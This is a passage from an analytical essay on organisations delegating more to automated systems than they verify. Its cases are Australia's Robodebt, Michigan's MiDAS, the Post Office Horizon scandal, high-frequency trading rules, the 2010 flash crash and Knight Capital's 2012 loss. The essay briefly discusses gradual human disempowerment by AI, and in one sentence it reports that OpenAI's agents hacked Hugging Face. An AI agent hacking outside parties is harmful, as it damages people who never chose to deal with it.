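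Suppose careful firms start with half of a market and grow by 2% a year, while careless firms grow by 10%. After ten years the careful firms have 32% of the market, and after twenty years 18%. The average level of checking across the market has fallen sharply, even though no firm has changed how much it checks.

Now suppose that each careless firm also has an 8% chance every year of an error that destroys it. Careless firms as a group then grow by an average of only 1.2% a year (1.10 × 0.92 = 1.012), which is slower than the careful firms. After five years, though, about two thirds of the careless firms are still in business, and these survivors have grown by 61%, compared with 10% for the careful firms. A manager who looks only at surviving firms would conclude that checking is a waste of money, and might copy the careless ones.

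Selection could therefore favor either careless or careful firms, depending on how often careless firms fail and how much they gain in the meantime. Neither Hendrycks nor Kulveit and colleagues measure either quantity. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) also questions the mechanism in *Gradual Disempowerment*, observing that such scenarios assume AI progresses without interruption while humans gradually lose power. If a few large failures frightened customers or led governments to restrict AI, careless firms might lose their advantage before they had displaced anyone.

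Hendrycks accepts that enough coordination could stop the process. Kulveit and colleagues are more pessimistic, partly because firms stop investing in human skills once they expect to automate the work. A firm that later wanted to restore its checks might find nobody left who could do them.

### When competition would have this effect

The argument assumes that firms win customers by skipping checks, that the resulting losses come late or fall on others, and that no binding rule requires the checks. The second condition is unnecessary when the losses are small, because the extra sales can outweigh them even if the firm pays at once.

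Large losses usually deter a firm unless it can avoid paying for them, for example by going bankrupt. Suppose an unchecked machine has a 5% chance of doing 1,000 of damage. The expected damage is 50, well above the threshold of 30 in the two-firm game. But a firm worth 100 can lose only 100, so its own expected loss is 5, and it skips the check even if the law holds it fully liable. Catalini and colleagues suggest compulsory insurance or capital requirements, which would help because someone with enough money to cover the damage would then have a reason to ask about the checks.

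Delay has a similar effect if managers care mostly about this year's results or expect to leave before the loss arrives. Catalini and colleagues give the example of Zillow, a property company whose pricing algorithm overvalued homes. It bought homes at those prices and built up a large hidden risk before its home-buying business collapsed in 2021. Zillow bore much of the loss itself, so external loss cannot be the main explanation. Delay fits the example better, but the example doesn't show that Zillow would have been more careful without competitors.

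A binding rule changes the game only if firms expect the regulator to enforce it. In the two-firm example, where the expected loss is 15, the expected fine for skipping has to add more than another 15. A fine of 100 is too small if the regulator catches one offender in ten, but large enough if it catches one in five. Catalini and colleagues expect heavily regulated industries such as finance and healthcare to start with narrow uses, such as drafting and sorting cases, and to resist full automation longest. Kulveit and colleagues worry that regulators will move more slowly than the technology, and that companies will use their growing wealth to influence the rules.

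The most doubtful of the three conditions is that skipping checks wins customers. In the game, the firm that skips takes 70 of the market. If it took only 54, a firm facing a careful rival would earn 54 − 15 = 39 by skipping and 40 by checking. Against a rival that skips, it would earn 35 by skipping and 46 − 10 = 36 by checking. Both firms would therefore check, even though they would still compete and bear the same loss from errors. If customers preferred the careful firm, competition would push both towards more checking.

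Careful firms can try to bring this about by selling reliability. Catalini told Murray, in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, that profits will go to businesses that know the risks of AI well enough to insure their customers against them. Such a firm could sell a guaranteed result instead of software. Suppose a careless supplier makes one error in 1,000 tasks and a careful one makes one in 10,000, and both promise customers $1,000 per error. The promise costs the careless supplier $1 per task and the careful one 10 cents. If the extra checking costs 50 cents per task, the careful supplier can charge less and still make a profit.

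Without a guarantee, buyers may be unable to tell the two suppliers apart. They then have no reason to pay more for the careful one, and Catalini and colleagues expect cheap, unchecked work to crowd out the rest. Guarantees also require a lot of capital, so they think a few large companies may provide most of the reliable work. A guarantee also protects only the person who holds it. An online shop could claim compensation if its refund program paid the wrong amount, but a shopper whose bank details the program sent to a stranger would not be covered, because the shopper never chose the supplier and has no contract with it.

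## The view that organisations overreach without any rival

In the two-firm game, even a firm without rivals would skip its checks if errors cost it less than checking. Several researchers who study accidents think that organisations do more than they can check because of tight budgets, habit, complexity and trust in computers, and that competition is only one cause among several. They can also cite the loss at Knight Capital, although Knight had many rivals. If they are right, a firm that lost all its competitors would probably still have a verification gap.

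### How checks wear away

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, small faults can combine in ways that the designers did not foresee. In a tightly coupled one, each step follows the last too quickly for anyone to intervene. A system with 50 parts has 1,225 possible pairs of faults and 19,600 possible sets of three, so testing every part leaves nearly all the combinations untested. Adding a safety device may not help, because it can interact with the other parts. On this account, an organisation can have a verification gap even when it tries hard to check.

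Diane Vaughan, also a sociologist, studied NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets. The design didn't allow for any such damage, but the shuttles kept returning safely, so engineers and managers came to accept some damage as normal, and later a little more. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. Nobody has to break a rule knowingly, because each decision looks reasonable by the standard the previous one set. Even 24 flights without losing a shuttle were weak evidence of safety, because the true rate of loss could still have been above one in ten.

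*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) pictures work as bounded in three ways. Crossing the economic boundary puts an organisation out of business, crossing the workload boundary demands more of staff than they can accept, and crossing the safety boundary leads to accidents. Managers push for efficiency to avoid economic failure, and staff look for easier ways to do their jobs. Both pressures move the work towards the safety boundary, which is much harder to see than the other two.

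The safety boundary is especially hard to see when an organisation has several layers of protection. Suppose the online shop's refund program makes one serious error a day, and three independent checks each miss one error in ten. An error then gets past all three about once in 1,000 days. If a manager drops one check to save money, an error gets through about once in 100 days, so there is a 74% chance that the manager sees savings and no harm in the first month. If someone in another department then drops a second check for the same reason, an error gets through about once in ten days. Rasmussen saw a similar pattern in the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge in 1987, where people in different parts of a shipping company had each tried to cut costs without seeing the combined effect.

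A later simulation, *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem*, reproduced this drift. This shows that the mechanism is coherent, but not how often real organisations drift. People can also easily tell a story of gradual decline after almost any accident. Public bodies offer a better test of whether rivals matter, because nobody competes with a welfare department for its claimants.

### Australia's Robodebt

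Australia's Department of Human Services used to compare the income that people on benefits declared with the income their employers reported to the tax office. Each year staff investigated about 20,000 of the most suspicious mismatches. An officer read the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for details before the department claimed any money back. From 2015 the department moved to a scheme, later known as Robodebt, that was meant to do nearly all of this online without staff. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, reported on the scheme in 2023. The Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the commission's overview.

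If someone did not reply or could not explain a mismatch, the system spread the income evenly over the period the employer had reported, often a whole year. But Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Suppose a student earned A$13,000 in six months of work and claimed benefits only in the other six, when she earned nothing. Averaging gives her an income of A$500 in every fortnight of the year, so the system treats her as having hidden income while on benefits and owing money. *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, an article in The Conversation by an expert who wrote a report for the commission, points out that students were particularly likely to have uneven earnings because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

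The original plan covered 866,857 mismatches from three tax years. Processing them at the old rate of 20,000 a year would have taken about 43 years. By late 2016 the department was sending 20,000 notices a week. It could not have reviewed every case by hand at that pace, but it could have compared a few hundred averaged debts with payslips, which would have immediately revealed errors this common. Instead it launched the full online system in September 2016 without properly evaluating its pilots, which had shown that only about 40% of people made contact. Averaging was therefore likely to decide most cases. By late January 2017 the system had used it to produce debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those in the online scheme. The commission called the removal of the human element "a key factor in the harm it did", according to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*.

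The problem was apparent early. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, had already warned that averaging might not be lawful. Within months of the full launch, newspapers were reporting many wrong debts. Yet the government did not stop relying on averaging alone until November 2019, after its Solicitor-General advised that averaged income could not prove a debt without further evidence. It later agreed to repay A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts.

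The motive was to save money. The government expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, and most of the savings depended on keeping staff out of the process. The department left its compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. The commission was struck by how far public servants went "to oblige ministers on a quest for savings". The savings never reached the forecast, partly because the department had overestimated the debts and partly because it had to bring in many temporary staff to deal with enquiries. Unchecked errors did cost the government money, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but the government still took almost three years to pull back.

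Drift explains only part of this, because some officials concealed what they knew. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official intentionally misled the Department of Social Services while the proposal was being prepared, and that another intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation of the scheme. It cleared four other people of corrupt conduct. The Ombudsman, relying on the department's own account, had reported in April 2017 that the system raised accurate debts from the available information. Ministers then used that report to answer their critics, which made the scheme harder to stop.

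### Michigan's MiDAS

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which decided whether people qualified for unemployment benefits and whether they had committed fraud. The agency let it make fraud findings without human involvement until August 2015. According to Government Technology, many of the accused faced charges of tens of thousands of dollars because Michigan imposed quadruple penalties, and the state could take the money from their wages and tax refunds.

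MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud during this period. The state re-examined 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965, or 93%, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). The headline of Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) applied the 93% to the state's fraud findings in general, but the error rate may have been different in the cases not yet re-examined. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that, in a later review of about 28,000 cases from 2013 to 2015, the agency had reversed 47.5% of those it had examined that year. Even if MiDAS was right in every case outside the first review, 39% of its 53,633 findings were wrong.

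A reviewer could have discovered errors this common in an afternoon. If 39% of findings are wrong, someone who reads ten at random has a 99% chance of finding at least one mistake. Michigan therefore omitted a check that would have taken little work, although reviewing every finding would have taken much more.

MiDAS still ran without human review for 22 months. Records reported by Government Technology indicate that officials should have known about a problem with its data more than a year before they restored human review. Appeals could also have warned them. The state auditor found that fraud findings were upheld in only 8% of appeals, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). That figure probably overstates the error rate, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. But many of the accused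 never appealed, and the auditor found that the agency's failure to notify people properly in 2014 had prevented them from appealing in time. A 2016 audit, reported in FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016), called on the agency to explain its accusations better.

There is less evidence about motive than in Australia. State officials refused to say how or why MiDAS had accused so many innocent people. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, an agency fund made up mostly of fraud fines grew from $3.1 million in 2011 to $155 million. The legislature passed a bill to use $10 million of the fund to balance the state's budget. The fines gave the state a financial reason not to check the accusations too closely, but that does not show that anyone acted on it.

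### The Post Office's Horizon

In about September 1999 the British Post Office, a state-owned company, began installing Fujitsu's Horizon accounting system in its branches. It held the postmasters who ran branches liable for apparent losses. People still decided whether to prosecute, but they relied on Horizon to determine whether any money was missing.

Some Fujitsu employees knew before the launch that the Post Office's Horizon system could show losses that had never happened, according to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025). Postmasters began complaining almost as soon as they had the system. But the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate" and used the data in court. The inquiry estimates that courts across the United Kingdom convicted about 1,000 people in cases that relied on Horizon. Many thousands more had to answer for false losses, and by mid-2025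 about 10,000 people were eligible for compensation. The families of thirteen people say their relatives killed themselves because of Horizon, which the inquiry could not establish but considers a real possibility.

Most of the prosecutions took place between 2000 and 2013. A thousand convictions over that period comes to fewer than eighty a year, few enough that experts could have examined the data behind each one. The Post Office kept insisting that Horizon was reliable until about 555 claimants won two court judgments in 2019, twenty years after the launch. People at Fujitsu had known about the fault since before the launch, so the delay was mostly in admitting it.

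The inquiry has not yet fully explained why the Post Office defended Horizon for so long. In *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, its chair, Williams (2026), wrote in July that he was still some months from finishing the remaining five volumes. One plausible reason for the long defence is that each conviction made the fault harder to admit, since doubt about one case would have cast doubt on all the earlier ones. That pressure can exist without any competitor. It may also predate Horizon, as *Post Office scandal* (Lloyd, 2026) reports a new investigation into software that the Post Office used before it.

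### What these cases say about competition

Robodebt and MiDAS show that an organisation can delegate more than it checks even without competitors, since no other organisation was competing to serve Australia's benefit claimants or Michigan's unemployed. The Post Office is a less clear example, because other shops compete with it for services such as bill payments, but its postmasters could not choose a different accounting system.

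Scandals at monopolies do not show that competition has no effect. Suppose 20 of every 100 monopolies have a serious verification gap, compared with 40 of every 100 firms with rivals. Competition would then double the rate, yet there would still be plenty of scandals at monopolies. To estimate the effect, researchers would also need to count the public bodies that automated similar decisions and checked them properly. Official inquiries rarely look at those bodies, because nothing went wrong.

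The three organisations also had less reason than many firms to fear their own errors. Each wrong debt, fine or shortfall brought in money, at least until somebody successfully challenged it. The online shop would also keep money if its program wrongly refused refunds, but if the program paid refunds to people not entitled to them, the shop would lose money and its accountant would probably notice. These public cases are therefore better evidence about firms that profit from their machines' mistakes than about firms that lose money from them.

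Someone who blames competition can reply that cost-cutting affects public bodies much as rivalry affects firms. A minister who demands A$1.7 billion in savings may put as much pressure on a department as a cheaper competitor puts on a company. Rasmussen's model allows for this, because managers in it push for efficiency whether the demand comes from a market or a treasury. He attributes several disasters to cost pressure in "an aggressive, competitive environment", but his list includes Chernobyl, a Soviet state power station, where the pressure cannot have come from ordinary market competition.

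This reply fits Robodebt well. But if every demand to save money counts as competition, no case could count against the claim that competition is to blame. The distinction also affects which remedies would work. A rule that binds every firm can end a race between rivals, but it would not have helped Australia's department, which had no rival. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) instead recommended that departments document the assumptions behind their savings estimates, and that the government consider giving a public body the power to audit automated decisions.

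Having no rivals also removes a source of correction. The economist Albert Hirschman, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), distinguished leaving an organisation from complaining to it. A shopper who cannot get a refund can shop elsewhere, but a benefit claimant can only complain. Australia's department made complaining difficult by leaving out the phone number, Michigan's agency by sending poor notices, and the Post Office by denying that anything was wrong.

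Public bodies may therefore overreach because they lack this correction, while firms overreach because their rivals push them to. Even if both had equally large verification gaps, competition could still make a difference, because the pressure it adds and the correction it provides could cancel each other out. The correction works only if the people harmed by an error are customers who can leave. Hugging Face was not OpenAI's customer when OpenAI's agents hacked it, so it could not have protected itself by switching to another AI company.

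## Do trading firms drop checks that cost time?

The agencies behind Robodebt and MiDAS had no rivals, so those cases can't show whether competition would have made them skip even more checks. Share trading is a good place to find out, because checking an order takes a measurable amount of time and in many trades the first order to arrive wins. We can therefore see what a firm loses to rivals by checking.

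High-frequency trading firms use programs that buy and sell within fractions of a second, far too fast for anyone to approve each order. They accounted for more than half of the trading in US shares, according to an estimate in the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). (The SEC is the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US share trading.)

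### The race to be first

Suppose a dealer offers to sell 1,000 shares at £10.00 each, and then news raises their value to £10.01. The dealer wants to withdraw the offer, and other traders want to accept it. The exchange handles messages one at a time, in the order they arrive. If a buyer's message arrives first, that buyer gains £10 at the dealer's expense, and later buyers get nothing.

The economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim described this contest in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015). They studied a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index, traded in Chicago, and a fund that tracks the same index, traded in New York. When the two prices drift apart, the first trader to notice can make an almost riskless profit. The median duration of these gaps fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 milliseconds in 2011. Faster trading changed who made the profit, but the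 amount earned from each gap hardly changed. Meanwhile, one company spent about $300 million on a cable that cut the round trip between the two cities from 16 milliseconds to 13.

Ordinary trading records show only the winner of a race. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, used records from the London exchange that also include failed attempts to trade or cancel. They found that each share in the FTSE 100 index had about one race a minute, typically lasting 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Races made up about 20% of trading volume. The average race was worth only about half the smallest step by which a price can move, but if shares trade in the same way elsewhere, the prizes add up to about $5 billion a year worldwide. Six firms accounted for more than 80% of wins and losses.

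In an invented example, two equally fast firms compete in 1,000 such races a day, each worth £5. Each firm wins half of them and earns £2,500. One firm then removes a check that takes two microseconds (millionths of a second) and starts winning 80% of the races. It now earns £4,000 a day, an extra £375,000 over 250 trading days a year. Its rival, now winning 20%, can get back to half by removing its own check. Both firms then earn £2,500 a day again, but without the check. Each has a reason to remove it unless it expects the resulting errors to cost more than £375,000 a year.

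In the earlier two-firm game, checking cost each firm 10 even if both did it. In trading, if a check delays both firms' orders by two microseconds, each still wins half the races. Checking puts a firm at a disadvantage only if its rival skips the check. Competition is therefore a more convincing explanation for a missing check in trading than in most industries, and a rule requiring every firm to check should cost the firms little.

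### Brokers that let orders through unchecked

Most traders reach an exchange through a broker, which is a member of the exchange and sends orders under its own identifier. With ordinary direct access, a customer's orders pass through the broker's systems, while sponsored access lets them go straight to the exchange, still under the broker's identifier. Some sponsoring brokers ran no pre-trade checks, which are automatic tests of an order's size, price and credit before it reaches the exchange. Traders called this unfiltered or "naked" access.

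The SEC cited a press report, based on a figure from the consultancy Aite Group, that unfiltered access made up 38% of average daily volume in the US stock market. Lime Brokerage, which commented on the SEC's proposed rule, gave a range of 10% to 38%, so nobody seems to have known the true share.

The exchange held the broker responsible for every trade under its identifier, yet the broker might not know what those trades were. Some brokers relied on customers' assurances that they had their own controls. Many customers may have had good controls, so "unfiltered" did not always mean unchecked. But the broker had let somebody else's program use its credit and could neither see nor stop the orders, so it had delegated more than it could verify.

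The SEC calculated how much damage a faulty program could do before anyone noticed. Programs could send more than 1,000 orders a second. At 1,000 a second, a malfunctioning program that kept ordering 300 shares at $20 a share would send 120,000 orders worth $720 million in two minutes. Smaller accidents had already happened. In September 2008 a single firm's erroneous orders made Google shares fall by as much as 93%. A year later the broker Southwest Securities announced a quarterly loss of $6.3 million, after a smaller broker that traded through it far exceeded its credit limits.

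Customers wanted unfiltered access partly because it was faster. WatersTechnology's *Aite* reports the consultancy's estimate that a typical direct-access connection took 4 to 8 milliseconds. A London race that lasts ten microseconds could be run 400 times in 4 milliseconds. Checking caused only part of this delay. Much of it probably came from sending orders through the broker's systems, since a broker could also run its checks on computers housed next to the exchange's.

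Besides speed, sponsored access helped customers keep their trading strategies secret and reduced their commissions. Exchanges also gave discounts to members with high volumes, so several traders could share one broker's identifier and pay lower fees. Some brokers might therefore have offered sponsored access even if customers had not cared about speed, although offering lower prices is also a way to compete.

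The checks were affordable, at least for large brokers, so the added delay was probably a bigger obstacle than the expense. Based on the SEC's figures, a broker would pay about $270,000 to build a system of checks from scratch and $40,000 to upgrade an existing one. Brokers who commented on the proposal thought this far too low and gave estimates of $500,000 to more than $2 million a year. Even those sums are modest for a firm whose customers' programs could place $720 million of orders in two minutes.

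The SEC knew that some brokers had so far refused to offer unfiltered access because of the risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect of firms that fear costly errors. It warned that without a rule, "competitive and economic pressures" could compel these brokers to offer it, though this was a prediction by an agency that wanted to justify its rule. Their caution did not keep unfiltered orders out of the market, because customers who wanted speed could go to a less careful broker.

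Nearly all of the 47 letters the SEC received supported the rule's aim. Wedbush Securities, a broker, wanted some checks to apply to every order, "thereby eliminating the performance or speed differential" and encouraging firms to use them. Firms might well write such letters if none of them could slow down alone without falling behind competitors. They might also write them if they already checked their orders and wanted competitors to bear the same burden.

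### The flash crash

Four months after the SEC proposed its rule, US share prices collapsed and recovered within half an hour. The staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, investigated the crash in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. At 2:32 that afternoon, with prices already falling, a large investor started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how long the sale took.

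High-frequency firms bought many of the contracts and soon began selling them, largely to one another. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. This trading increased the volume, which caused the investor's program to sell faster, although few other buyers had appeared. The contract's price fell more than 5% in four and a half minutes. Then a safeguard at the Chicago exchange stopped trading in it for five seconds, and the price began to recover.

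Individual shares fell further. Many firms had set their programs to pause after a sudden price movement so that staff could find out what was happening. As the programs paused, serious offers to buy or sell disappeared. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices over 60% above or below those of a few moments earlier, some at a penny or less and some at $100,000. Most prices were back to normal by three o'clock, and the exchanges later cancelled the extreme trades.

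Competition for speed explains little of what the seller did. Once in the previous twelve months, it had sold a similar number of contracts over more than five hours, using both staff and programs that took price and time into account. On 6 May it finished in about twenty minutes, using a program with no minimum price. It could easily have set one, although it might then not have sold everything, and competition gave it no obvious reason to leave this check out.

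The high-frequency firms are a harder case. Competition had filled the market with firms that traded quickly and held very little, so they couldn't absorb such a large sale. But their own checks were working as intended when their programs paused. Each firm protected itself by leaving the market, and other investors bore the consequences. No firm was responsible for checking how all the programs would behave together.

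Some of the selling pressure may also have been fake. In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with placing large orders he meant to cancel, and said he had contributed to the crash.

When the SEC adopted its rule in November, it cited the crash as an example of how fast prices could now move. The rule would probably not have stopped the seller, because it covers securities and not futures, and each of the program's orders might have passed a test of size, price and credit anyway. The five-second pause worked better because it was based on activity across the whole market, and it gave no trader an advantage because it stopped everyone at once.

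### What happened when every broker had to check

Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, requires brokers to run automatic checks before an order reaches an exchange. The broker must set a credit limit for each customer and a limit for its own trading. The checks must also reject orders whose price or size looks wrong, that appear to be duplicates, or that are for securities the customer may not trade. With narrow exceptions, the broker must control the checks rather than leave them to the customer. Its chief executive must certify every year that the checks comply with the rule.

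The credit limit applies to orders sent, not only to trades completed. Goldman Sachs had suggested counting only completed trades. The SEC refused because a fast program can build up an enormous exposure before its trades go through, but it let brokers discount orders that are unlikely to lead to a trade.

A broker can also save time by dividing a customer's limit among exchanges, so that it doesn't have to add up the customer's orders across all of them before each new order goes through. If the customer has a limit of $1 million and uses five exchanges, the broker may set a fixed limit of $200,000 on each. The customer then can't use the unspent part of one exchange's limit on another.

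SEC (2011) gave brokers extra time to develop and test the credit checks, and the last provision took effect in November 2011. A broker could spend those months testing without worrying about losing customers to one that skipped testing to be ready sooner.

The SEC expected the rule to slow orders, make shares harder to trade and raise costs, but thought the extra safety was worth it. In *Unfiltered market access and liquidity*, Chakrabarty, Jain and colleagues (2021) found that the credit checks did slow orders and drove out some strategies that depended on speed, but that shares became easier to trade and trading costs fell.

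They argue that dealers had more time to change their prices after news. A dealer who expects to lose £10 each time a faster trader accepts an outdated offer has to recover that money from everyone else by charging buyers more and paying sellers less. Competition between brokers had helped to remove checks. Once the checks were back, dealers had fewer such losses, and competition between them passed the whole benefit on to the investors who traded with them through lower prices.

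Some strategies left the market after the rule took effect, which is good evidence that some traders had profited from skipping the checks. If a credit check that takes a tiny fraction of a second makes a strategy unprofitable, much of its profit came from speed. But Chakrabarty and colleagues measure trading costs, not accidents, so their result does not show how many errors the rule prevented.

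The departures also mean that the check did not slow everyone equally, unlike in the example of the two firms. Adam Afshar, who ran an AI-based trading firm, told a conference that the rule could create a two-tier market in which brokers "trade fast and customers trade slower", Markets Media reported. A broker has to check its own orders too, but it does not have to send them through another company's systems first.

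Brokers therefore began to compete on how fast they could check. Some boasted of their speed, according to the Chicago Fed's *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (2012). Suppliers later built specialised chips that run pre-trade checks in well under a microsecond. This competition was useful, because faster checks benefit customers and everyone else. But a broker can also save time by checking less, and its customers may not mind.

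The market access rule has survived a change in the SEC's attitude to regulation. In 2026 the agency proposed to abolish its trade-through rule, which stops trades at prices worse than the best one displayed elsewhere, and to let competition shape the market instead. The proposal, *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* (2026), would also amend the market access rule, but apparently only because that rule contains an exemption that refers to the trade-through rule.

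### Checks that stayed weak

Carol Clark and other researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago interviewed more than 30 people from trading firms, brokers, exchanges, clearing houses and technology suppliers. Clark published the results in October 2012, after the rule had taken effect. Most of the trading firms that had built their own systems applied fewer pre-trade checks to some strategies than to others, and said they did this to save time. This is the most direct evidence that competition for speed removes checks, because the firms were explaining their own practice. They also had no obvious reason to invent an explanation that made them look reckless.

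These firms were not necessarily breaking the law. The rule applies to brokers, and many trading firms are not brokers. Some of those interviewed also traded futures, for which the CFTC had adopted separate rules only that April. A firm might also have relied on someone else to catch a bad order. Some brokers in turn relied entirely on the exchange, whose checks might not stop every error. Clark concluded that each firm needs its own controls, and that a check at the exchange has the advantage of slowing all of its traders by the same amount.

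In the Chicago Fed study, two of the four clearing brokers, two thirds of the firms trading with their own money, and every exchange had experienced at least one program going out of control. The researchers found no clear pattern in the causes.

A few trading firms changed old code and put it into live use within minutes. One firm added more pre-trade checks after a program went out of control, then had a second incident because somebody fixing the original fault had introduced a new one. Testing the repair for a day would not have slowed any orders, so the race to be first at the exchange cannot explain skipping the test. The firm might have feared losing a day's profits to its rivals, or it might just have been careless.

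Clark also reports that people at every stage of trading wanted regulators to define good practice and monitor whether firms followed it. We would expect this from firms that want to check but would fall behind their competitors if they alone did so. Clark's later article, *Market structure, incentives, and fragility* (2014), names technology and regulation alongside competition as causes of the move to high-speed trading, so firms would probably have automated a great deal even without competition.

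Violations continued after the rule applied to every broker. The SEC first enforced it in 2013, against Knight Capital. In 2016 the SEC fined Merrill Lynch $12.5 million for setting its limits so high that they were useless. For one stock, Merrill would accept an order for up to 5 million shares, 63 times the average daily volume of about 79,000. Between late 2012 and mid-2014, Merrill's orders disrupted the market at least 15 times.

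Merrill's high limits saved no time, since a computer checks an order against a limit of 5 million shares as quickly as against one of 50,000. A high limit does have a commercial advantage, because it seldom rejects an order that a customer meant to place. The industry association SIFMA similarly warned in 2010 that a test for duplicate orders could harm clients by blocking genuine ones. Competition for customers might therefore have encouraged Merrill to set loose limits, but the firm could also have chosen them carelessly and never looked at them again.

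Brokers also cannot easily tell when a competitor has set weak limits, though they can tell when one offers access without any checks, because the competitor advertises it. FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, still listed problems with market access controls in its oversight report for 2025.

A firm can also lack checks that it has time to run, as Citigroup did in London in May 2022. A trader there meant to sell $58 million of shares but mistyped the order and created a sale of $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The rest went to a program that sold $1.4 billion of shares across Europe before the trader cancelled the order. The bank had no limit that would have rejected the whole order, and the trader could dismiss a list of warnings without reading all of them. The program was supposed to spread the sale over the rest of the day, so Citigroup was not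 in a race and could have spent several minutes checking the order. Two UK regulators fined Citigroup a total of £61.6 million in 2024.

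## Did competition cause the Knight Capital loss?

The American broker Knight Capital was working to a deadline. The New York Stock Exchange was opening a new trading programme on 1 August 2012, and Knight had changed its software so that its customers could take part from the first morning. The software went wrong as soon as the market opened. Knight, which handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes.

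### How the failure happened

The fullest account is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings. The fault was in a router, a program that split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges.

Until 2003, Knight used a function in the router called Power Peg. A counter added up the shares traded, and Power Peg stopped once it had filled the customer's order. Knight then stopped using Power Peg but left the code on its servers, where a program could still call it. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code. Nobody retested Power Peg, so Knight didn't notice that the function would no longer stop once an order was filled.

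The new code for the exchange's programme was meant to replace Power Peg. It reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no setting that had switched the old function on. This was safe only if every server had the new code. Knight began installing it on 27 July, a few servers at a time, and a technician missed one of the eight servers.

At 8:01 on 1 August, an internal system began e-mailing staff about an error described as "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these e-mails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff did not usually read them when they arrived.

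After the market opened, seven servers worked correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending orders regardless of how many shares it had already traded. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, nearly 19,000 per order. Six weeks earlier, Knight's chief executive had told Congress that the firm typically made about 4 million trades a day (Joyce, 2012).

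Knight's staff then made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that had it, which let incoming orders set off Power Peg on those servers too. By the time the orders stopped, Knight had unwanted holdings of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and had sold about $3.15 billion more than it owned in 74 others.

### What the missing checks would have taken

The SEC identified the checks that Knight lacked but did not estimate what each would have cost, so the last column is a rough guess.

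| Missing check | What it could have done | Likely effort |
|---|---|---|
| Retest Power Peg after moving the counter | Revealed the fault in 2005 | A day or two |
| Have a second technician check the installation | Found the missed server before 1 August | Under an hour per release |
| Treat the error e-mails as alerts | Given up to 89 minutes' warning | A few hours to set up |
| Compare orders leaving the router with those entering it | Stopped the first order that overran | A few weeks of programming |
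| Link a firm-wide limit to an automatic stop | Halted trading within seconds | Months, across several systems |
| Write an incident procedure | Told staff when to disconnect the router | A few days, plus practice |

Knight already had some of the parts of an automatic stop. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped the router when the account passed it. The unwanted positions grew by an average of more than $2 million a second that morning. The program staff used to monitor the firm's risk did not display the limits or raise an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. One of Knight's trading groups had strategies that shut down automatically when they hit a limit, so the firm knew how to build such a stop.

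An incident procedure would also have saved a lot of money. *Trading Program Ran Amok, With No 'Off' Switch* (Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced, 2012) reported that the exchange contacted Knight within minutes of the opening, and that traders elsewhere were astonished that nobody had used a kill switch. If Knight had disconnected the router after five minutes, it would have lost about $50 million at the average rate, and probably less, because trading volume did not peak until 9:58.

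Knight could have found the missed server by comparing eight machines, and a limit on the firm's total position works whatever the cause of the error. Some experts thought at the time that no amount of checking would have been enough. Cendrowski (2012), in *Why Knight won't be the only one*, quotes an engineering professor who said that a trading program can be in around 10¹⁰⁰ states, and that nobody can know how it will interact with thousands of other programs until it is running. That is true of trading software in general, but it isn't what went wrong at Knight.

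Only two of the checks, the order comparison and the firm-wide limit, had to run during trading, so only those could have slowed Knight's orders. The comparison could have run alongside the router and halted it at the first mismatch, without delaying good orders. The limit would have been the most expensive check, but Knight lost about as much every twelve seconds as the most pessimistic brokers had expected to spend on all their checks in a year.

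Knight had therefore delegated more than it was checking, though not more than it could have checked.

### The evidence that Knight was racing

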